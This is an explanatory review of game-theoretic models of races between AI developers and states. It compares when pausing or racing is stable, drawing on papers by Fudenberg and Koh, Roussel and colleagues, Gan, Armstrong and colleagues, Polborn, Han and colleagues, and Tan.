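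*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises some of the same doubts about Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who favours an American lead. It argues he seems to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and could then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses.

Aschenbrenner, quoted in the August essay, argues against a treaty because breaking out of one would be too easy. If a state could win before its rival noticed, a preventive attack would be less likely and T would rise again. Katzke and Futerman reply that the necessary data centres would be too large to hide, but concede that better algorithms or training spread over many sites could change this.

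They also claim that verification could be far from perfect, since each state needs only enough confidence that the other is complying. The confidence required depends heavily on the payoffs. They illustrate the trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 for mutual cooperation, 2 for defecting alone, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. (Read in the usual order, their printed table gives the 2 to the lone cooperator, which would contradict the text.) A player with these payoffs should cooperate if he is at least 11 per cent confident that the other will cooperate.

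Another of their examples implies a much stricter standard. In it, a state thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of keeping control if it builds superintelligence, and considers a rival's success as bad as extinction. The state should hold back only if it is at least 90 per cent sure that the rival will too. If war and the other dangers cut its chance of surviving its own project to 50 per cent, 50 per cent confidence would be enough. So the case for tolerating weak verification depends on racing being very dangerous, not only on the game being a trust dilemma.

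### If the rival goes ahead anyway

A common argument for racing is that others will build the technology regardless, so the danger will exist whether or not one joins. This is a claim about how much risk joining adds, and the models differ on that more than is apparent from their conclusions.

In Conitzer's game of self-improving AI, whether racing survives a large risk depends on how much damage the second party adds by starting. Starting gains a party 1 and does damage r to both. If the damage doubles when both start, then at an r of 3/2 each party does better to hold back whatever the other does. If the damage stays at r when both start, the same r gives a stag hunt. Both parties get −1/2 if both start, but a party that holds back alone gets −3/2, and starting remains the best reply to starting however large r is. If the second party added half as much damage as the first, mutual restraint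 would be stable from an r of 1, and the race would remain stable until r reached 2.

For the version without doubling, Conitzer offers a story about two neighbours who like candles and share a duplex that may be extremely flammable. If it is, one neighbour's candles are enough to burn it down, so if one is already lighting candles, the other might as well do the same. Conitzer finds this equilibrium odd, because the natural default is not to light candles. His best explanation is that the neighbours got into the habit when candles were small and harmless, as AI developers did with less ambitious systems. He also warns that the story makes the risks of self-improving AI sound better understood than they are.

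The August essay and the RAND study both assume that a second racer adds no danger. In the RAND study, c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a cautious country facing an accelerating one gives up 1.2 in the example above without reducing c. Mutual acceleration is therefore an equilibrium however large c is. Abraham and colleagues say that the game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one, but they don't work out that case. If the first country to accelerate caused a loss of 1 and the second added 1.5, the example would become a game of chicken. Abraham and colleagues regard chicken as unrealistic for AGI because their version would require assumptions such as a cautious country being more likely to win.

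In the August essay, building is the best reply to building unless doom is certain, because only the winner's system can cause doom. If each system instead carries an independent chance q of causing doom, holding back is the better reply to a builder once q exceeds v/d. With doom nine times as bad as winning is good, pausing together becomes stable when q reaches 10 per cent, and racing together stops being stable at 11 per cent. In a reply to a reader, the author noted that if a loser's misaligned system could also cause doom, pausing could be the only equilibrium throughout the upper range of risks.

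In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue for a moratorium on self-interested grounds. Their result falls between these cases. Two states each race or pause. If the winner has raced, there is a 15 per cent chance, based on their interpretation of expert surveys, of a catastrophe in which both states lose C, measured in units of the value of a safe win. Racing raises a state's chance of winning by an amount that depends on a parameter σ. They call σ technological uncertainty, but some state always wins in the model, so σ in effect measures how little speed matters. Their formulas give these thresholds for two equally capable states.

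| Assumptions | Pausing together is stable from a C of | Racing together is stable up to a C of |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Winner's advantage of 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, one racing state has a 12.3 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, because it beats a pausing rival 82 per cent of the time. If the second state also races, the chance of a catastrophe rises to 15 per cent. That is an increase of only 2.7 percentage points, so racing survives until a catastrophe is almost nine times as bad as a safe win is good.

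A pause in this model is also weaker than a moratorium, because a state that pauses can still win. When both pause, one of them still gets superintelligence, with no risk. The formulas therefore compare a reckless race with a risk-free one. If a real moratorium meant giving up the benefits for decades, R would be lower and the thresholds higher.

Unequal capabilities change the result. Suppose the assumptions of the first row hold, but one state would win 88 per cent of the time at equal speed. At a C of 3, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. Above a C of about 3.6, the only equilibrium is for both to pause. Both states fear the catastrophe equally, but the laggard has more to gain from speed, so its choice decides the outcome. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more states would make a moratorium harder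 and that differing beliefs about C would also matter, but they model neither.

| Model | Holding back together is stable if | Extra danger from a second racer | Racing together is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | c exceeds (0.5 − w)(A − B) | None | Always |
| *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* | q exceeds q* | None | Unless doom is certain |
| Conitzer, damage doubles | r exceeds 1/2 only for preferring restraint, and 1 for keeping to it | As much as the first | Until r reaches 1 |
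| Conitzer, damage doesn't double | r exceeds 1 | None | Always |
| Roussel and colleagues, first row above | C exceeds 1.6 | 2.7 points on top of 12.3 | Until C reaches 8.9 |

Whether a race continues depends on how bad it would be to lose, as well as on the added risk. How bad losing would be does not affect q*, but it matters once the rival is racing. In the version of the August essay with independent dangers, racing breaks down at 11 per cent because losing the race is only a ninth as bad as doom. A state that regards defeat as no better than extinction, as in Katzke and Futerman's example, would go on racing at any level of risk if its rival did. Assurances about how a winner would treat the loser could therefore help to end a race, even if nobody's estimate of the danger changed.

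Roussel and colleagues argue that the conditions for a moratorium are closer to being met, citing open letters, opinion polls and international summits as signs that people increasingly fear a loss of control. But C is relative to the value of winning, and whatever convinces governments that superintelligence is dangerous may also make them think it is powerful. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven based on the preprint, concedes that the major powers' investments and rhetoric suggest they still think the benefits of racing outweigh the drawbacks.

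A reader of that essay disputed that there are two racers. In his view, the race to superintelligence is mostly an American framing, while China mainly wants cheap models in wide industrial use. If he is right, the United States is choosing between racing alone and mutual restraint, and the argument that a rival will build superintelligence anyway doesn't apply. But China could start racing if it came to believe that the United States would not stop.

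## A race in continuous time against a moving safety threshold

In the race models above, each side either races or holds back, and a player who holds back while the other races often does little to reduce the danger. A real developer can slow down for a while, watch its rival and speed up again. It can also be ahead or behind, and a leader's restraint may matter far more than a follower's. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety advances at its own speed.

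The paper responds to public calls to slow AI development. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" the technology, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. In September, Dario Amodei argued for slowing work on capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the leading firms. Fudenberg and Koh ask when profit-seeking firms would slow to a safe pace without government intervention.

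### Speeds, safety and profits

Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. The threshold represents the state of safety research or how well institutions have prepared.

The danger depends on D, which is how far the more advanced firm's capability is above the threshold. There is no danger while D is zero or negative. Once D is positive, disaster arrives at a hazard rate λ(D), which may jump when the leading firm passes the threshold and never falls as D grows. Disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm that is behind adds nothing to the hazard, so two firms racing side by side are in no more danger than one racing alone, which corresponds to y = x in the two-by-two game.

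A firm with capability A₁, facing a rival with capability A₂, earns profit at the rate

$$e^{\alpha A_1-\beta A_2}, \qquad \alpha>\beta>0.$$

If both firms race, their profits grow at rate α − β. Firms discount future profits at rate r and weight them by the chance of survival.

The *racing strategy* is to develop at full speed in every position. The *pacing strategy* depends on where the firm stands:

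- Firms that are level race if they are below the threshold and advance at speed g if they are on it. If they are above it, they pause until safety catches up, unless they are so far above it that racing on is worth more.
- A firm that is behind races until it catches up.
- A firm that is ahead chooses its best reply to a racing follower. It races to some distance above safety, which may be zero or unlimited, and then pauses until either safety or the rival catches up. If it is on the threshold and chooses to let the rival catch up, it advances at speed g.

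Both strategies depend only on the current capabilities and the safety threshold, so neither firm has to remember who broke an agreement. An equilibrium in strategies of this kind is called *Markov perfect* if neither firm could gain by departing from its strategy in any position. Even without memory of past violations, the pacing strategy deters a firm from breaking away, because the rival races after it and the firm then has to let the rival catch up or race for good.

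### When pacing becomes possible

Suppose that the firms are level and on the threshold. For each unit of current profit, pacing together forever is worth

$$P(0)=\frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)}.$$

If the hazard of a race were a constant λ, racing together forever would be worth

$$R(0)=\frac{1}{r-(\alpha-\beta)+\lambda}.$$

When the hazard grows during the race, the *effective hazard*, λ^eff, is the constant hazard that would give racing the same value. It is an average of the changing hazard, weighted by the discounted profit the firms could expect at each moment, so the hazard early in the race counts more than the hazard later.

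At an effective hazard of (1 − g)(α − β), pacing together is as good as racing together, and this is also the lowest hazard at which the firms can sustain pacing. Below it, racing together is better than pacing together, and either firm can secure at least the value of a joint race by racing away from the tie. That firm then leads, so it faces the same hazard as in a joint race, and its profits are at least as high whatever the rival does. An agreement to pace therefore cannot hold. Above the cutoff, a firm that breaks away can expect no more than the value of a joint race, because its rival responds at once.

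In the deadlock with separate rounds, there was a range of danger levels at which both players preferred cooperation but could not sustain it, because a defector earned T for a whole round before the other could respond. That range disappears when players can respond instantly. Fudenberg and Koh find that it returns when firms can hide their capabilities until deployment.

In this version of the model, the firms are in deadlock below the cutoff, since both prefer the race. Above it, both prefer to pace and can sustain pacing if each trusts the other to do the same. Neither case is the prisoner's dilemma named in the headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

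### When racing stops being stable

Suppose the rival will race whatever happens, and a firm with a lead is on the threshold. If the leader paces, the growth rate of its profits falls by (1 − g)α, because its own capability grows more slowly while its rival's grows as fast as before. When both firms pace, each firm's growth rate falls by only (1 − g)(α − β), because the rival's slower progress offsets (1 − g)β of the loss. The leader therefore loses more by slowing down alone, and does so only if the effective hazard is above (1 − g)α.

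| Effective hazard | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Yes | No |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − g)α | No | Yes |

The size of the middle region depends on β, which measures how much a rival's progress reduces a firm's profits. If β were close to zero, the cutoffs would nearly coincide, and firms would hardly need to trust each other.

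Fudenberg and Koh work out a case for the middle region with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2. The cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. The paper doesn't specify the unit of time. If the unit is ten years, firms discount the future at 30 per cent a year, and profits grow by 10 per cent a year in a joint race and by 5 per cent when both firms pace. The cutoffs are then 5 and 10 per cent a year, and the effective hazard is 9 per cent a year.

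The actual hazard in this case starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the safety threshold. Racing is still an equilibrium, even though two firms that race from the threshold have a 33 per cent chance of disaster within five years and an 80 per cent chance within ten.

To see why, suppose that one firm is on the threshold and leads by 0.1, which is a year of full-speed development. It could pace for two years, until its rival catches up, and then race. It would face no danger while pacing, but its profits would stand still, because its own progress and its rival's cancel out. It would then face the same race from the threshold, but without its lead. Pacing first is worth 0.3396 per unit of current profit and racing at once is worth 0.3448, so the leader races. If it could trust its rival to pace after catching up, pacing would be worth 0.370, and the leader would pace.

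The table repeats this comparison with an effective hazard from each of the other two regions.

| What the leader does | Effective hazard 0.4 | Effective hazard 0.9 | Effective hazard 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races at once, as does the rival | 0.417 | 0.345 | 0.313 |
| Paces until the rival catches up, then both race | 0.379 | 0.340 | 0.322 |
| Paces until the rival catches up, then both pace | 0.370 | 0.370 | 0.370 |

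The leader races at 0.4 even if its rival would later pace, and it slows down at 1.2 even if its rival never will. At 0.9, its choice depends on what it expects the rival to do.

### Why a leader's restraint matters

In the two-by-two game with y equal to x, a player saved nothing by holding back against a defector. Here, too, a firm that is behind or level with a racing rival saves nothing by holding back, because the rival's capability determines the hazard.

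A firm with a lead, by contrast, creates the whole hazard through its own capability, so it can remove all the danger by keeping its capability at the moving threshold until its rival catches up. If the hazard is high enough, this safe period is worth more than the growth the firm gives up, and racing in every position is no longer an equilibrium strategy.

This argument relies on one firm having a lead, which never happens if two firms start level and both race. If each were certain that the other would race whatever happened, each would still race at any hazard, but at a high hazard that belief would be wrong. Unlike a player in the two-by-two game, a firm can pause and let its rival take the lead, which gives the rival a selfish reason to slow down. Pausing costs the firm some profit, but it also gives the rival control over the danger.

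### When safety is already far behind

Firms in the pacing equilibrium don't pace themselves from every starting point. In the worked case, the paper's formulas imply that firms level with each other will pause only if they are less than about 0.65 above the threshold, which is equivalent to six and a half years of full-speed development. At that distance, the hazard is about 41 per cent a year and safety would need 13 years to catch up, so two paused firms would have only a 7 per cent chance of surviving the wait. Beyond that distance, the firms race until disaster comes, because racing, though even more dangerous, brings higher profits in the meantime.

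Because the danger continues during a pause, firms that would keep an agreement today may refuse the same one after a few more years of racing, even though the danger has grown.

A leader that is slightly above safety may also race a little further before it pauses. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, g is 0.9 and the effective hazard is 0.2018, just above the upper cutoff of 0.2. The leader races briefly, then stops until its rival catches up. Both firms then wait for safety and pace. So the firms may take some avoidable risk even when the hazard is high enough to rule out the racing equilibrium.

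### Faster safety, greater danger and more patience

Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and greater patience all favour pacing. Each can only widen the range in which pacing is an equilibrium and narrow the range in which racing is one.

Faster safety progress favors racing by making it less dangerous, but it also favors pacing, because firms that pace can advance faster and so give up less growth. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the second effect is at least as strong as the first, provided that the hazard doesn't rise ever more steeply with distance. With a constant hazard of 0.4, an α of 2 and a β of 1, racing is the only equilibrium when g is 0.5, racing and pacing are both equilibria when g is 0.7, and pacing is the only equilibrium when g is 0.85.

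When the hazard rises in proportion to distance from the safety threshold, faster safety progress may not be enough to eliminate the racing equilibrium. As g approaches 1, racing firms pull away from the threshold more slowly, so racing adds both less danger and less growth. In the worked case, the racing equilibrium disappears when g reaches about 0.66. If the hazard rose half as steeply, racing would remain an equilibrium however close g came to 1.

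Patience matters because a race is most dangerous in its later stages. In the worked case, lowering the discount rate from 30 to 20 per cent a year raises the effective hazard from 9 to 11.2 per cent, which is above the upper cutoff, so only pacing remains an equilibrium. If the hazard were the same at every distance above safety, patience would have no effect on either cutoff. In the games with separate rounds, by contrast, patient players were always easier to deter, because a defector weighed an immediate gain against a later loss. In this model, the extra profit from racing also builds up over time.

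### Threats and taking turns

Fudenberg and Koh also consider strategies that depend on past conduct, including grim trigger, with pacing as the cooperative move. They prove that permanent pacing is possible exactly when, at every capability level the firms reach while pacing, each firm does at least as well by pacing together as by racing together. When this condition holds, grim trigger sustains pacing.

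The result holds for many profit functions besides the exponential one. It requires that a firm's own progress raise its profit at a rate of at least α, that its rival's progress never raise that profit, and that the hazard never exceed (1 − g)α. The limit on the hazard makes the threat to race credible, because no firm would want to slow down once the race had begun. With exponential profits, the condition for pacing is again an effective hazard of at least (1 − g)(α − β), so threats do not let firms sustain permanent pacing at any lower hazard.

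Threats can, however, sustain arrangements that both firms prefer to pacing. If the hazard is constant, lies between the two cutoffs and is less than α − r, the firms can take turns, with one racing while the other waits. Each firm's expected profit grows so fast during its own turn that the long waits are worthwhile. As in the deadlock with separate rounds, taking turns can be better for the firms than both mutual restraint and a joint race. But here it also exposes them to dangers that pacing would avoid, so the sustainable outcome that profit-seeking firms most prefer need not be the safest.

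With so many possible strategies, Fudenberg and Koh look for limits that hold in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. Below the lower cutoff, a permanent joint race is the only equilibrium outcome for firms that start level on the threshold, provided that

$$r+\lambda^{\text{eff}}>\frac{\alpha^2+\beta^2}{\alpha-\beta}.$$

When α is 2 and β is 1, the right side is 5 and the effective hazard has to be below 0.5, so the discount rate must exceed 4.5. That is 45 per cent a year if the unit of time is ten years. For more patient firms, a low hazard still rules out permanent pacing, but the paper doesn't show that a race is the only alternative.

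At higher hazards, a firm can secure a minimum payoff by pausing, because this leaves the rival in the lead and the rival's interest in surviving protects both firms. Since each firm is guaranteed this payoff after a pause, the rival can also count on it when considering an earlier pause. Repeating the argument raises the guarantee further, up to a limit. If that limit exceeds the value of a joint race, two firms that start level on the threshold will not race forever, whatever the threats or promises, because either would do better by pausing.

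The same guarantee limits the chance of disaster by any given date, because an equilibrium that was too dangerous would leave at least one firm with less than it could secure. The proof requires a discount rate above α and g above 1/2, so it does not cover the worked case, where g is exactly 1/2.

### More firms and permanent stops

A third firm would change both the profits and the danger. Suppose each rival's progress still reduces a firm's profits by as much as before. If α is 2 and β is 1, three firms that advanced together would gain nothing, since 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. They would prefer to pace together at any positive hazard, so the lower cutoff would be zero. The upper cutoff would stay at 1, because a leader would still give up (1 − g)α by slowing down alone. More competitors can therefore make a general slowdown more attractive without making the race less stable.

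The danger may also come from every firm, not only the leader. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models several labs that each choose what share of their computing power to spend on capability research, and each add to the hazard. His main scenario has three labs and, by assumption, a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if they race. If one lab cuts its research almost to zero, the others reduce theirs from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. If a common rule held all three to the same low share, it would fall to 6 per cent. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if two firms are tied and one slows down, the danger does not fall unless the other slows too. In Gan's model, a lab that slows down reduces the danger whatever its position in the race, but one lab's restraint achieves only about a quarter of the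 reduction that the common rule would.

A pause in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* is also reversible. *Racing to Ruin*, a companion paper from July (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes instead that a firm that stops can never resume. Its model has only transition risk, so the danger ends when both firms stop.

With the profit function used above and a steadily rising hazard, two firms would do best to stop together when the hazard reaches α − β. In every equilibrium of the companion model, however, at least one continues until the hazard reaches α, where a monopolist would stop. In the worked case, that is 20 per cent a year instead of 10. Neither firm can rely on an earlier joint stop, because a firm that has stopped for good cannot punish a rival that carries on. Being able to resume development makes the threat of punishment possible, so it supports an agreement to pause even though it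 might look like a weakness.

The companion paper also finds that the same upper limit on how far the technology advances holds for any number of firms, if they can all see immediately when a rival stops. Each firm knows that if it stops, the others will see this and have reason to stop too.

### Safety that depends on what firms do

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the safety threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do. If safety researchers need the latest systems to make progress, pausing capabilities work would also slow safety research, so waiting would achieve less. If firms fund safety research themselves, each has a reason to leave the expense to its rival, since both benefit.

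Gan's model also casts doubt on the finding that faster safety progress favours restraint. Making safety research 25 per cent more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 per cent if the labs kept the same speed, but they race faster, so it falls only to 66 per cent. When he raises every lab's safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, the labs raise capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe is still 54 per cent.

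The two models disagree because safety progress has a different effect in each. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a faster-moving threshold lets firms that pace advance faster, so they give up less by showing restraint. In Gan's, safety knowledge reduces the danger of whatever the labs build, so a delay removes less danger and the labs gain less from restraint. Whether safety research slows a race may therefore depend on whether firms treat it as a limit on how far they can safely go or as protection that lets them go faster.

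Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit the speed of development. In his model, such measures can reduce the danger, but they don't slow the race.

### Prizes, costs and losses to others

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms earn profits continuously, and a firm that falls behind loses them gradually. A final prize for the winner would make a lead more valuable and slowing down riskier. Gan's main scenario includes such a prize, and labs spend 50 per cent of their computing power on capability research. They would spend 0.33 per cent if speed didn't affect who won the prize.

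Development costs nothing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which makes racing look better than it is. Suppose racing cost a firm a fifth of its profit, and pacing, at half the speed, cost a tenth. With the numbers of the worked case and a constant hazard, the same payoff comparisons would give cutoffs of about 0.22 and 0.67, instead of 0.5 and 1. Firms that had to pay for computing power out of current profits would therefore be more willing to slow down than the basic model implies.

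The firms also ignore everyone else's losses. If a firm cared as much about those losses as about losing all its own future profits from pacing, the lower cutoff would halve, from 5 to 2.5 per cent a year in the worked case. If it cared nine times as much about others' losses as about its own, the cutoff would be 0.5 per cent. Both figures assume that the hazard is constant and that outside losses grow in step with profits. At hazards between 0.5 and 5 per cent, two firms that care only about profit would choose to race, while firms that cared nine times as much about others' losses would prefer to pace. A regulator, or a law that made firms liable for harm to others, would therefore help most when the danger is too small for the firms to restrain themselves.

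## Races that end with a winner

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can race, pause and race again for as long as they survive, and neither can eliminate the other by getting ahead. A race to AGI may differ, because many people expect the first developer to gain an advantage so large that nobody could catch up or retaliate. If so, defection could end the repeated game by producing a winner as well as by causing a catastrophe.

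A winner no longer has to fear punishment, and he keeps the long future. A more valuable future therefore increases the temptation to defect as well as the deterrent, whereas it only made players more careful when defection could only destroy it.

### How large a prize undoes cooperation

As before, a lone defector gets T in the round and has a chance x of destroying the future for both players. Now suppose that if the future survives, he also has a chance w of winning a permanent prize, worth V at the start of the next round. If he wins, the game ends and the loser gets nothing more. Otherwise, the game goes on. If both players defect, they stay level and neither wins.

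Write C for the value of steady cooperation, R/(1 − δ). Against an unconditional cooperator, a single defection is worth

$$T+\delta(1-x)\left[wV+(1-w)C\right].$$

This exceeds C, and so undoes unconditional cooperation, if

$$V \;>\; C+\frac{\delta xC-(T-R)}{\delta(1-x)w}.$$

The numerator is what a defector's net loss would be without a prize. The prize has to make up for that loss and also replace the cooperation the winner gives up, which is why C appears on its own.

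With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a δ of 0.9 and an x of 0.1, C is 30. Without a prize, defecting loses 2.7 − 2 = 0.7, so cooperation needs no threat of punishment. If w is 0.1, any prize above 38.6 makes defection profitable. Spread over all later rounds, that is about 3.9 a round, not much more than the 3 from cooperation.

A threat helps only if the game continues. The table gives the prize above which a player does better by defecting, for the same δ and x and with independent losses.

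| Chance of winning, w | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against grim trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 116 | 2,721 |
| 0.1 | 38.6 | 275 |
| 0.5 | 31.7 | 58 |
| 1 | 30.9 | 30.9 |

A defector who rarely wins will probably face retaliation, so only an enormous prize tempts him. If he always wins unless disaster strikes, grim trigger is no better than unconditional cooperation, because the other player never gets to retaliate.

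A greater danger still deters defection. If x is 0.5 and w is 0.1, the prize has to exceed 286 to make defection worthwhile, even when nobody would retaliate. But an x of 0.2 deters much less in the deadlock with payoffs of 2.4, 2, 1 and 0.6. Unconditional cooperation was stable there without a prize, but with a w of 0.1 it fails once the prize V exceeds 15.6. A winner who just kept earning 2 a round, the payoff from mutual defection, would already have a prize worth 20.

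The prize also makes it harder to stop a race that has begun, because a player who holds back alone may lose for good. With payoffs of 15, 13, 11 and 10 and an x of 0.1, two defectors would each prefer to stop for a round without the prize. With it, both prefer to carry on if losing is worth nothing and stopping gives the rival more than about a 7 per cent chance of winning.

### Why patience may not help

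Suppose that the winner earns v in every later round, so that V is v/(1 − δ). As δ approaches 1, the immediate gain from defecting becomes negligible, and cooperation without punishment is stable only if

$$v \;<\; R\left(1+\frac{x}{(1-x)w}\right).$$

The fraction on the right is the chance of ruin divided by the chance of victory. When x and w are both 0.1, the limit on v is 6.3 a round. So if winning is worth 7 a round, unconditional cooperation is not stable, however patient the players are.

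Patience gives such a player a stronger incentive to defect. He gains 2.5 by defecting once when δ is 0.9, and 7.9 when δ is 0.99. Without the prize, he would lose 0.7 by defecting at the lower δ and 27.7 at the higher. An appeal to the long-term future may therefore fail to persuade a rival who thinks he can win it, unless he also believes that ruin is likely compared with victory.

### Cutting safety to finish first

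Developers choose how much care to take as well as whether to race. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives an early model of the choice about care. Several teams compete to build the first AI, which the model assumes will be powerful enough to transform the world, and a team can finish sooner by skimping on safety.

In a small example with two teams, each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI would be safe. Its speed is its skill minus its safety level, and one team is more skilled by 0.2. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if its rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity.

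If the more skilled team chooses a safety level of s, the weaker team can overtake it only by going below s − 0.2. Overtaking is worth almost s − 0.2 to the weaker team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The weaker team therefore overtakes if s is above 0.2/e, so 0.2/e is the highest safety level at which the leader can still win. If each team thinks the other's victory is as bad as a disaster, e is 1, the leader's safety level is at most 0.2, and the chance of disaster is at least 80 per cent. If e is 0.5, the chance can fall to 60 per cent. If e is 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

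*Racing to the precipice* likewise reports that enmity can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. In the example, halving the skill gap would halve the safety level the leader can maintain and still win. The paper also finds that teams may take more risks when they know more about each other.

Polborn (2025) points out in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* that Armstrong and colleagues assume only one team succeeds and only that team's precautions matter. In his own model, every player brings a technology to the contest, and the least restrained technology determines the risk. Loosening the restraints on a technology makes it stronger, but loosening them beyond some unknown point destroys everyone.

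Polborn's historical example is the Manhattan Project. Some of its physicists feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, wrote that he had first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to run any such risk. He later decided to go ahead if the chance was below about three in a million. Polborn doubts that anyone could have bounded the risk so exactly, since the calculation depended on having chosen the right physical model.

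In his model a catastrophe costs each player 1, surviving without winning is worth 0, and winning is worth π. If the players' strengths are x₁, x₂ and so on, player i wins with probability

$$\frac{x_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j x_j^{\alpha}}.$$

Here x measures strength instead of a loss share, and α measures how decisive an advantage is. Against one rival, being 1 per cent stronger raises the chance of winning from 50 per cent to 50.7 per cent if α is 3, and to 57.4 per cent if α is 30.

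In any equilibrium without randomisation, all players choose the same level of restraint. A player who is more careful than somebody else could improve his odds of winning by being less careful, without adding to the danger. For the same reason, showing no restraint is always an equilibrium if nobody else shows any. Whether the players can sustain a safer equilibrium depends on the player who values winning most, because he has the strongest reason to show less restraint.

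Suppose that two players each have a π of 0.1, so each fears a catastrophe ten times as much as he values winning, and that risk rises in proportion to strength. By Polborn's formula, the safest equilibrium has a 6.7 per cent chance of catastrophe if α is 3 and a 42 per cent chance if α is 30. In the second case, each player's expected payoff is −0.39. If both stayed at the safe level, each would have an even chance of the prize and no risk of catastrophe, for an expected payoff of 0.05.

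The analysis assumes that the players end up in the safest equilibrium. Polborn notes that this is the only equilibrium left if they move in turn, but players who move simultaneously may well end up in a worse one.

### Copying a rival's choice

In a long enough race, a careful developer might discipline a reckless one by becoming reckless too. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) examine this in *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* with three kinds of developer. One is always safe, one is always unsafe, and the third, the conditional developer, is safe in the first round and then copies its rival's last move. The payoffs match those of the innovation-zone model described earlier, with an income of 4 to share in each round and a final prize of 10,000.

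If safe work would take 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 a round, far more than the income. Copying the rival is then useless, because being safe in the first round puts the conditional developer half a step behind. Both move at the same speed afterwards, so the unsafe developer takes the whole prize.

This explains the threshold of 0.78, above which the population in the short race tends to become safe. If a developer is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival, being safe earns it half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, or a quarter on average. Being unsafe earns it the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, or three quarters on average, and it gets the prize 1.5 times as fast. Being unsafe is therefore better for the developer unless the risk of disaster reduces the return from it by more than seven ninths, or about 78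 per cent. A conditional developer does no better than one that is always safe, so the threshold is the same for both.

If the race lasts a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 a round and the developers care about income. The conditional developer loses a little in the first round and then earns as much as its unsafe rival. With the payoffs 2.4, 2, 1 and 0.6, and with nobody detecting unsafe work, the same comparison gives these thresholds:

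- Both developers do better if both are safe once the risk exceeds 50 per cent.
- Always being safe beats always being unsafe once the risk exceeds about 64 per cent.
- Being conditionally safe beats always being unsafe once the risk exceeds 50 per cent, if a developer that turns unsafe in retaliation runs the same risk as any other.

In the long race, copying the rival closes the whole gap between what would be best for both developers and what they are likely to do. Han and colleagues found a similar contrast in their simulations. At a 75 per cent risk of disaster, unsafe developers make up 81 per cent of the population in the short race, but only 13 to 20 per cent in the long one. Conditional safety does better than unconditional safety when monitoring is weak, but worse when monitoring is strong.

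The outcome depends on how close the developers think the prize is. Han and colleagues infer that advertising AGI as imminent could itself speed up the race and weaken safety, because it would persuade developers they no longer had time to respond to each other.

In a later version of the work, Han and colleagues report that the short-race thresholds stay the same if a disaster hurts both developers. This may be partly because a developer who has lost the prize has little left to lose in a disaster. The result would be less relevant if the disaster were far worse than losing the race.

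### A ruin shared by leader and follower

That is the case that Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, takes up. Two states are developing AGI, and each decides when to deploy it. Whoever deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. AGI is worth V if it is safe, which has probability p, and p rises as the states spend more time on safety research. The leader pays a cost of I. If the AGI is unsafe, both states lose D. Assuming that the follower gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are

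$$\text{Leader: } pV-(1-p)D-I \qquad\qquad \text{Follower: } -(1-p)D.$$

Leading and following carry the same expected loss, so it drops out when a state compares them. Leading is better if V exceeds I/p, however large D is. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

If p is 0.8, I is 10 and D is 100, each state would rather lead than follow once V exceeds 12.5, but the leader's expected payoff is negative until V reaches 37.5. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region, where states deploy even though they expect to lose by it. At a V of 20, for example, the leader expects −14 and the follower −20. Raising D to 1,000 moves the upper edge of the region from 37.5 to 262.5 but leaves the lower edge at 12.5, so a worse catastrophe enlarges the region without delaying deployment.

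Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. During the Cold War, a state that refrained from a first strike could expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason it had to wait. Waiting does not give the follower in the AGI race the same protection.

### What the cancellation requires

Tan's condition compares leading with following. When V is 20, both states would be better off if neither deployed, since each would get 0 instead of −14 or −20. The comparison excludes that outcome, but this is valid only if the rival is certain to deploy.

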